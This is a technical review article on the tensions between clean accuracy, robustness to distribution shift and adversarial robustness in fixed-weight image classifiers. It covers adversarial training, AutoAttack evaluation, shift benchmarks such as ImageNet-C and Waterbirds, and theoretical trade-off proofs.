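# Clean accuracy, out-of-distribution generalisation and adversarial robustness in frozen neural networks

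## The three objectives and what it means to freeze a network

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In most current systems, the function is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network by running labelled examples through it and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce its errors. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the network applies the same function to every picture it receives in use.

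Researchers judge such a network on three measures. Clean accuracy is how often it correctly labels pictures of the kind it trained on. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how often it stays correct when the pictures change, for example because of fog or a new camera. Adversarial robustness is whether it stays correct when someone tries to fool it by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described such altered pictures, now known as adversarial examples, in 2013. Training that improves one of these measures often worsens another, and researchers do not agree on why. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification, much of it from CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

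### The three scores

Write $f$ for the network with its weights fixed, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label, and $P$ for the distribution that supplies both the training pictures and the ordinary test pictures. Clean accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on a fresh draw from $P$:

$$\mathrm{Clean}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

$P$ is unknown, so in practice the score is the percentage of correct predictions on a held-out test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) put the sampling error for a test set of 10,000 images at ±1 percentage point with 95% confidence, which is too small to explain gaps of several points.

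Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy has the same form, with a different distribution $Q$ over the same classes:

$$\mathrm{OOD}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Robust accuracy returns to $P$ but lets an attacker add a perturbation $\delta$ to each picture, up to a size $\varepsilon$ (the perturbation budget):

$$\mathrm{Robust}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big)$$

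The words "for every" are inside the probability, so the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition and assumes that the attacker knows the network completely. Since $\delta=0$ is always allowed, a network's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy. The two scores conflict only in comparisons between networks, where the function with the best robust accuracy may have worse clean accuracy than another function.

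The bars around $\delta$ stand for a norm, a measure of size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the picture, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in l-infinity. A digital picture stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A pixel with values 120, 200 and 40 could become 128, 192 and 48. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture at once. The other common CIFAR-10 budget, 0.5 in l2, allows a change of about 2.3/255 per number if the attacker spreads it evenly, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels instead. For ImageNet the usual l-infinity budget is 4/255. Researchers choose these budgets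 so that no permitted change should change the picture's true label.

### Finding a perturbation, and training against it

Attackers cannot try every perturbation, so they use the loss $L$ to guide their search. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it.

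The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and computes, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It shifts each number by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, pulls back any number that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value (the projection), and repeats:

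$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection that pulls the picture back within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. To check whether the search was getting stuck in poor spots, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but later attacks showed that PGD with ordinary settings can miss many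 adversarial examples on other networks.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. The goal is to find weights that keep the loss low even after the attacker has done its worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big)$$

In practice it runs as follows.

1. Take a small batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Run PGD on each picture against the network's current weights.
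3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack afresh, because the weights have moved.

Step 3 treats each perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, and Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

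Adversarial training made networks more robust but lowered their clean accuracy. A wide network for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Network size also mattered, since small networks that ordinary training could make accurate gave every picture the same label after adversarial training.

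The min-max objective has no separate term for unaltered pictures. TRADES, a widely used variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds one. *SORA* (2026) describes TRADES as minimising the ordinary loss on clean pictures plus a weight $\beta$ times a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a picture and on its perturbed version. The usual value for CIFAR-10 is $\beta=6$. A larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on keeping the output stable and less on clean accuracy.

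### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for the usual budgets, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused more errors, so a weak attack makes a defence look good.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss that people used when running PGD. No single step size works well for every network. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. Multiplying a network's final scores by a large constant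 is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions. One published CIFAR-10 network still classified 79.67% of pictures correctly under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail, and the user has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. It was more than 10 points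 lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those.

They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest attack possible. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it, and lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at 94.78% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still treats it as the accepted protocol when measuring how much clean accuracy 186 robust models lost. However, AutoAttack is slow. For *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed 80 attack runs per network to measure robust accuracy on shifted pictures as well, so they switched to an attack that was about 32 times faster and gave similar results.

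### Kinds of shift

OOD accuracy depends on which $Q$ is used. Li and colleagues separate corruption shifts from natural shifts. Shifts that break a spurious correlation matter just as much for the question here.

A corruption shift degrades the ordinary test images with noise, blur, artificial snow or heavy compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) scores a network by averaging its accuracy over many such corruptions. This score measures average-case performance, whereas robust accuracy measures the worst case. A corruption is often plainly visible and may change pixel values by far more than 8/255, but it isn't designed against the network being tested. A network can therefore be accurate on foggy images and inaccurate on adversarial ones, or the reverse.

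A natural shift comes from new images taken or gathered under different conditions, without artificial processing. The researcher has much less control over what has changed.

The remaining kind of shift concerns which features the network relies on. A core feature, such as the shape of a bird, determines the label in every distribution under consideration. A spurious feature, such as the lake behind the bird, correlates with the label in the training data but need not elsewhere. When that correlation breaks, the lake becomes a misleading cue for a network that relies on it. Because the same cue was useful on $P$, this kind of shift can create a direct trade-off between clean accuracy and OOD accuracy.

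The main test sets are these.

- CIFAR-10-C (corruption): CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial noise, blur, weather and digital distortions.
- ImageNet-C (corruption): ImageNet validation pictures under 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-V2 (natural): 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.
- ImageNet-A (natural): 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes, which *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) kept because a standard network, ResNet-50, gets them wrong.
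- ImageNet-R (natural): 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and the like in 200 classes, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- ObjectNet (natural): photographs of objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- Waterbirds (spurious correlation): birds cut out and pasted onto water or land backgrounds, from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

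A drop on one of the natural sets is hard to interpret by itself. Accuracy falls by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in how the set was built and estimated a drop of only 3.6% after correcting for them. ImageNet-A consists of images selected because ResNet-50 got them wrong, so a score on it partly reflects how much a model resembles that network. Its "adversarial" images contain no perturbation, so they belong under OOD accuracy. *ObjectNet* reported a fall of 40 to 45% in performance, but *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) objected that some of this may come from cluttered scenes, since the models had trained on more or less isolated objects. ObjectNet also fits more than one category, because randomising the background is a way of breaking a spurious correlation.

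Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, which makes it easier to interpret. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This equals the accuracy under the worst $Q$ among all mixtures of the four groups, because a mixture's accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies and cannot fall below the lowest of them. Ordinary training gave 97.3% on average, weighted as in the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports results on Waterbirds, along with a version that has corrected labels.

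### What freezing rules out

A frozen predictor keeps the weights it had at deployment, and its answer for one image does not depend on any other test image. Many image networks contain layers that rescale their internal signals using a mean and a variance, which are normally computed from the training data and then fixed. If the operator recomputes them from each incoming batch, the weights stay the same, but the label for an image now depends on the other images in its batch, so the network is no longer frozen. Methods that use test inputs in this way are called test-time adaptation.

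The designers of a frozen network must choose a single function for inputs from $P$, inputs from $Q$ and inputs chosen by the attacker, before they know which of these the network will receive. A predictor that adapts can use one function on the original distribution and a different one after processing a few hundred foggy pictures.

There is an intermediate case, in which a system with fixed weights does extra work on a single picture. It might average its answers over several crops, or run an optimisation loop that cleans up the picture before classifying it. If the procedure is deterministic, the result is still one function from pictures to labels. All three formulas apply, and so does any theorem that covers every possible function. Measurement is the trouble. Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any classifier with an optimisation loop or randomness in its forward pass, along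 with those whose gradients are zero, because such features often defeat standard attacks without making the network much more robust. A high robust accuracy from a system of this kind means little until somebody has built an attack specifically for it. (A method that changes its weights for one picture and then restores them also computes a single function, but it counts as adaptation, since the weights respond to a test input.)

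### Three things "tradeoff" can mean

People who say there is a tradeoff between the scores may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The existence claim is that no function does well on all three scores, however much data and computing power is available. A simple limit of this kind exists when the attacker's budget is very large. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Every function must give the grey picture a single label, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. Whether a similar limit exists at a budget of 8/255 depends on the pictures.

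The learning claim is the weaker claim that a good function exists but the available data are not enough to find it. In a version of Waterbirds where every waterbird in the training set was over water, "label the bird" and "label the background" would fit the data equally well, and no number of further pictures from $P$ would separate them. Limits on network size are related to this claim but do not fit it neatly, since a good function may exist that no network of the given size can compute.

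The training claim is weaker still. The claim is that a good function exists and the data would support it, but current methods do not find it. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used the same pictures but trained for the worst group instead of the average, with a strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 84.6%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.6%. Most of the original failure came from the training procedure. However, their method needed extra information about which group each training picture belonged to.

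Papers tend to conflate these claims. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting anomalies in video, reports that adversarial training reduced clean performance and calls the tradeoff an inherent characteristic of such methods. But its comparison of the same system with and without adversarial training supports nothing stronger than the training claim. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the tradeoff by a proof that the two goals can conflict under certain distributions, and by features that help with ordinary images but are sensitive to small perturbations. It then lists several remedies, including extra unlabelled data, which pushes the frontier outward. The proof concerns existence, while the effect of extra data would be expected if either the learning claim or the training claim were true.

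Each kind of evidence bears on a different claim. A proof about a stated distribution can establish the existence claim for that distribution, but it does not show whether photographs resemble it. Proofs about sample size address the learning claim. Training experiments and comparisons of finished models give the most direct evidence about the training claim. A single network that scored well on all three objectives would also refute the existence claim for its data, but no number of networks that fell short would prove it. Comparisons with adaptive predictors test whether committing in advance causes part of the loss in performance. However, an adaptive predictor also sees the test inputs, so its success does not show that a better frozen function exists.

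## Proofs that the most accurate predictor can differ from the most stable one

Suppose the designers of a classifier know the distribution $P$ exactly. They can then compute the probability of each label for every possible input. A function that always gives the most probable label, called a Bayes classifier, has the highest clean accuracy any function can reach. It may still make errors, because the same input can occur with different labels. If no function has both this clean accuracy and the highest possible robust accuracy, more data or a larger network will not remove the conflict, because it exists even when $P$ is known exactly.

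### Many weak features against one strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution for which no such function exists. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input consists of $d+1$ numbers, called features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

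With $p=0.95$, the strong feature $x_1$ equals the label $y$ 95% of the time. Each of the $d$ weak features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at $\eta y$ but reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. The classifier with the highest clean accuracy therefore has to rely mostly on the weak features.

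Now give an attacker an l-infinity budget of $2\eta$, which is 0.06 in this example. The attacker subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. Their mean was $\eta y$ and becomes

$$\eta y-2\eta y=-\eta y,$$

which is the mean they would have if the label were $-y$. The altered weak features follow exactly the distribution of the opposite class, so no test on them can reveal the change. The averaging classifier drops from 99.9% accuracy to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, and a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ therefore scores 95% on both clean and robust accuracy.

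One might hope for a compromise that uses the weak features a little. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on every such compromise:

$$\text{clean accuracy}\ \ge 1-\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{robust accuracy}\ \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate when the strong feature and the weak ones all point to the true label, and $b$ its error rate when the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. The clean error is $pa+(1-p)b$, which is at most $\delta$ by assumption. Then the attacker reverses the weak features. With probability $p$, the strong feature points to $y$ and the weak ones to $-y$. An unaltered input with label $-y$ and a wrong strong feature looks exactly the same, so the classifier answers $y$ only as often as it would get that input wrong, which is at rate $b$. With probability $1-p$ every feature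 points to $-y$, and the classifier answers $y$ at rate $a$. Putting these together, and using $p\ge 1/2$ for the first inequality,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ pb+(1-p)a\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\big((1-p)b+pa\big)\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta=0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the bound is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ attains this last bound. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the bound on robust accuracy by 19 percentage points.

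The conflict comes from using the same function for both ordinary and attacked inputs. Someone who knew whether an attacker was present could get 99.9% accuracy on ordinary inputs by using the weak features and 95% on attacked inputs by using $x_1$.

Tsipras and colleagues also analysed how training affects a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on this distribution, with unlimited data and a slightly larger $\eta$. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training works perfectly here. It sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, which raises robust accuracy to $p$ but also lowers clean accuracy to $p$.

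### Clean error, boundary error and the TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of a two-class classifier into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the clean error, the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack. $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the boundary error, the share of inputs it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The averaging classifier in the example above has a clean error of about 0.1% and a boundary error of about 99.7%. The classifier based on $x_1$ has a clean error of 5% and a boundary error of 0%.

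Both parts of this equation could be zero, so the equation alone does not imply a conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave a one-dimensional example where they cannot both be zero. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its clean error is 0%, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% error on both measures, and no function has a lower robust error.

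The split suggests a training objective with a term for each part. Training cannot work with the errors directly, because an answer is either right or wrong and small changes in the weights usually leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues replaced each part with a smooth loss that bounds it from above, and proved that nobody can tighten this bound without assuming something about the data or the classifier. For many classes, the resulting TRADES objective is

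$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand term penalises a change in output between $x$ and the perturbed input $x'$, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. It contains no label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. The search for a perturbation has to start slightly away from $x$, because at $x'=x$ the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero.

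Later papers write the weight $1/\lambda$ as $\beta$. In the striped example, a weight near zero leads to the Bayes classifier and a very large weight leads to the constant answer. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised its robust accuracy (under PGD) from 26.5% to 50.6%. This confirms that the weight works as intended, and Zhang and colleagues took it as confirmation of their theory. But varying one method's setting cannot show whether a function that the method did not produce does better on both scores.

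### How much clean accuracy the conflict costs

A conflict that exists may still be too small to matter. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, calculated its size for two Gaussian classes. The classes have means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The most accurate classifier is linear and weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The most robust one, for an l-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, is also linear, with weights

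$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\varepsilon z^*)$$

where $z^*$ has entries between $-1$ and $1$ and brings the two class means as close together as the budget allows. If the features are uncorrelated, this simply moves each entry of $\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and discards any feature whose mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$. It is the same effect that removed the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

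Subtracting the same amount from unequal numbers changes their proportions, so the two classifiers usually differ. For uncorrelated features and classes of equal size, they agree only if all the nonzero entries of $\mu$ have the same magnitude and that magnitude is at least $\varepsilon$. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues call this symmetry unimaginable in practice, so some conflict between accuracy and robustness is almost certain for Gaussian classes under an l-infinity attack.

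However, it is small. For classes of equal size and a small enough budget, they proved that

$$\text{loss of clean accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{2C\,\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,m}\,e^{-m^2/8}$$

where $m$ is the distance from the midpoint to either class mean, measured relative to the spread of the data, and $C$ is a number that is zero when the two classifiers agree. A lower bound, also proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, holds when the features are uncorrelated and every entry of $\mu$ is at least $\varepsilon$ in size. The square appears because clean accuracy is at its peak at the Bayes classifier, and near a peak a small tilt costs very little.

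In an example with two uncorrelated features, each with standard deviation 1 and with means 2 and 1, the Bayes classifier weights them 2 to 1 and has 98.73% clean accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the robust optimum weights them 1.9 to 0.9 and loses less than 0.002 percentage points of clean accuracy. With a budget of 0.2, the weights are 1.8 and 0.8, and the loss is a little over four times as large but still under 0.008 points.

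This is consistent with the theorem in which four more points of clean accuracy lower robust accuracy from 95% to 19%, because the two results assume different attack budgets. Applied to the weak features alone, the budget condition here would require $\varepsilon\le\eta/2$, whereas the attacker in the other model has $2\eta$. Below the threshold, the robust classifier reweights its features slightly. Once the budget exceeds a feature's mean, the classifier has to drop that feature, and if most of the accuracy came from thousands of such features, that accuracy is lost.

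Whether the most accurate predictor is also the most stable depends on the norm used to limit the attacker as well. If both classes form round clouds, an l2 attacker does best by pushing inputs straight towards the other class, which leaves the best dividing line where it was. An l-infinity attacker changes every feature by the same amount, which tilts the line. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, studied a related attacker who shifts the whole test distribution within a fixed distance. They found that, with unlimited data and changes measured in l2, the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness vanishes for linear classification of Gaussian classes but remains for linear regression.

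Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They consider any two-class distribution that meets certain smoothness conditions and allow every possible classifier. A two-class classifier amounts to a region of the input space where the answer is "yes". They asked how far the region with the lowest adversarial error can lie from the Bayes region, and measured this by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the space,

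$$\text{distance}\ \le\ \begin{cases}C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners (locally Lipschitz)}\\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smoother}\end{cases}$$

For an l2 attacker, "smoother" means that the direction of the boundary changes gradually. Other norms have their own versions of this condition, and the l-infinity version permits some shapes with flat sides and corners. Examples also indicate that neither rate can be improved.

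The data must also meet some conditions. Both classes need continuous densities that do not change abruptly near the boundary, and every point of the space must have some chance of occurring. The gap between the two labels' probabilities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which rules out broad areas where the labels are nearly tied.

A rough calculation gives the accuracy lost when the boundary moves by about $\varepsilon$. On the Bayes boundary both labels are equally probable, so choosing either gives the same expected accuracy. Away from it, choosing the less probable label lowers expected accuracy in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The move changes the predicted label in a strip of width about $\varepsilon$, where the loss per input is at most about $\varepsilon$. The total loss is therefore of order $\varepsilon^2$, in line with the Gaussian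 result. With corners, the same reasoning gives a loss of order $\varepsilon$.

These rates improve greatly on an earlier bound by two of the same researchers, which was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ for inputs with $d$ numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so even with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ is 0.998, which made the old bound useless for pictures. The new exponents don't depend on $d$, but the constants do. In the smooth case $C_1$ is proportional to $d$, and for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget $d\varepsilon$ is about 96. Two pictures can differ by at most 1 in l-infinity, so the remaining constant, which nobody has measured for photographs, would have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to exclude anything.

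The bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies to a network of any size, because the proof above never uses linearity. Morris and colleagues wrongly count it as a result about linear classifiers when they contrast their own result with earlier work on simple families of classifiers. The two results differ in the data they cover. The model with weak features does not meet the conditions of Morris and colleagues, because $x_1$ takes only two values and so has no continuous density, and because the budget is large compared with $\eta$. The striped example also fails the conditions, because the label switches abruptly at every stripe.

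### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image classification has no inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For such data, they construct a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier is 100% accurate on both clean and perturbed inputs.

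They then measured l-infinity distances in four image sets, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. Restricted ImageNet groups a selection of ImageNet classes into broad categories such as dogs and fish. The argument requires distances greater than twice the budget.

| Image set | Budget used by Yang and colleagues | Distance required (twice the budget) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
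|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. The Restricted ImageNet figure similarly leaves out three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. Some of these budgets are smaller than those other researchers use, but the distances are still large enough for budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 (about 0.016) on ImageNet.

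The measurements rule out the striped example as a description of these images. If photographs of cats and dogs alternated at a spacing of 8/255, a large sample should contain some opposite-class pairs that close, but this one contains none. The measurements also guarantee that some function correctly classifies every image in these training and test sets at these budgets, apart from the few excluded ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee such a function for the whole distribution, which the theorem concerns. They argue that very similar images from different classes, if they exist, are too rare to have appeared in the test sets.

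The measurements are much weaker evidence against the weak-feature model. L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single number, so two CIFAR-10 pictures are at least 0.212 apart if one colour value in one pixel differs by 54 on the 0 to 255 scale. Unrelated pictures nearly always differ by that much somewhere. The same would be true of data from the model of Tsipras and colleagues. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, two inputs differ on any given weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The largest of 10,000 such differences is almost certain to exceed 4 for every opposite-class pair in the sample. The separation test requires a distance of only 0.12 at a budget of 0.06, so the sample would pass by a factor of more than thirty, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the distribution it comes from.

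Yang and colleagues note that the classes in that model overlap, because Gaussian features can take any value, and that the bound applies only when the budget is at least twice the offset of the feature means. They add that budgets for real images are much smaller than the separation they measured, but that separation is a distance between individual examples, not an offset of means. In the sample just described, the offset is 0.03 and the smallest distance is above 4. Showing that the bound does not apply to photographs would require knowing how much of a network's accuracy depends on features whose class averages differ by less than the budget, which nearest-neighbour distances do not measure.

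### Which label an altered input should have

The attack on the weak features leaves the label unchanged. An appendix to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes this step, arguing that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples. The objection has substance because, with 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, a typical altered input is more than three million times as likely to have come from the opposite class as from the original one, even when its strong feature still shows the original label. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore correct if judged by the distribution alone.

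This undermines the theorem only if the label depends solely on the numbers in the input. In that case, the attacker has changed the label, and robust accuracy counts a correct answer as an error. But the label of a stop sign photograph comes from the object in front of the camera, and altering the pixels does not change the sign. Robust accuracy is meant for cases like this, and the theorem holds for them.

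Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, located the fault in the loss used for training. Write $p(y|x)$ for the true label probabilities and $q(y|x)$ for the model's. The usual robust loss is, in effect,

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\big\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

where $B(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbed inputs and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a measure of difference that is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose a blurred picture shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly altered copy does so with probability 0.7. A model that outputs exactly these numbers pays a penalty, because its 0.7 for the copy differs from the 0.9 for the original. In general the true probabilities do not minimise this loss, and the training favours a model that is too smooth. Their alternative,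 SCORE, compares the model with the truth at the same point:

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\big\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Now the true probabilities give a loss of zero, and the most accurate model is also the most robust.

This criticism of the training loss is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether robust accuracy conflicts with clean accuracy, because robust accuracy depends only on the final label. For robust accuracy, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label is the same for every permitted perturbation of an input. Under that assumption, SCORE and the usual definition give identical results, and the Bayes classifier maximises both clean and robust accuracy. The assumption therefore rules out any conflict, and it is false for both the stripes and the weak-feature model.

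SCORE also can't be computed for real images, because the true probabilities are unknown. Pang and colleagues derived bounds that led them to train with squared error instead of KL. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a small TRADES network from 81.5% to 83.5%, while its AutoAttack score stayed about the same (49.1% before and 49.4% after). They acknowledge that a tradeoff remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of adversarial training. They argue that a robust network should keep its final label constant under perturbation, but that its internal representation may change.

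In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes that alter a picture's true label, as judged by humans, but not the classifier's answer. These changes violate the assumption of a constant label. They are the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples, which alter the classifier's answer but not the true label. Such errors are hard to avoid because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same l2 size as barely noticeable random noise. A classifier that recognises the goldfinch and is stable against every change of that size must also label the pineapple a goldfinch.

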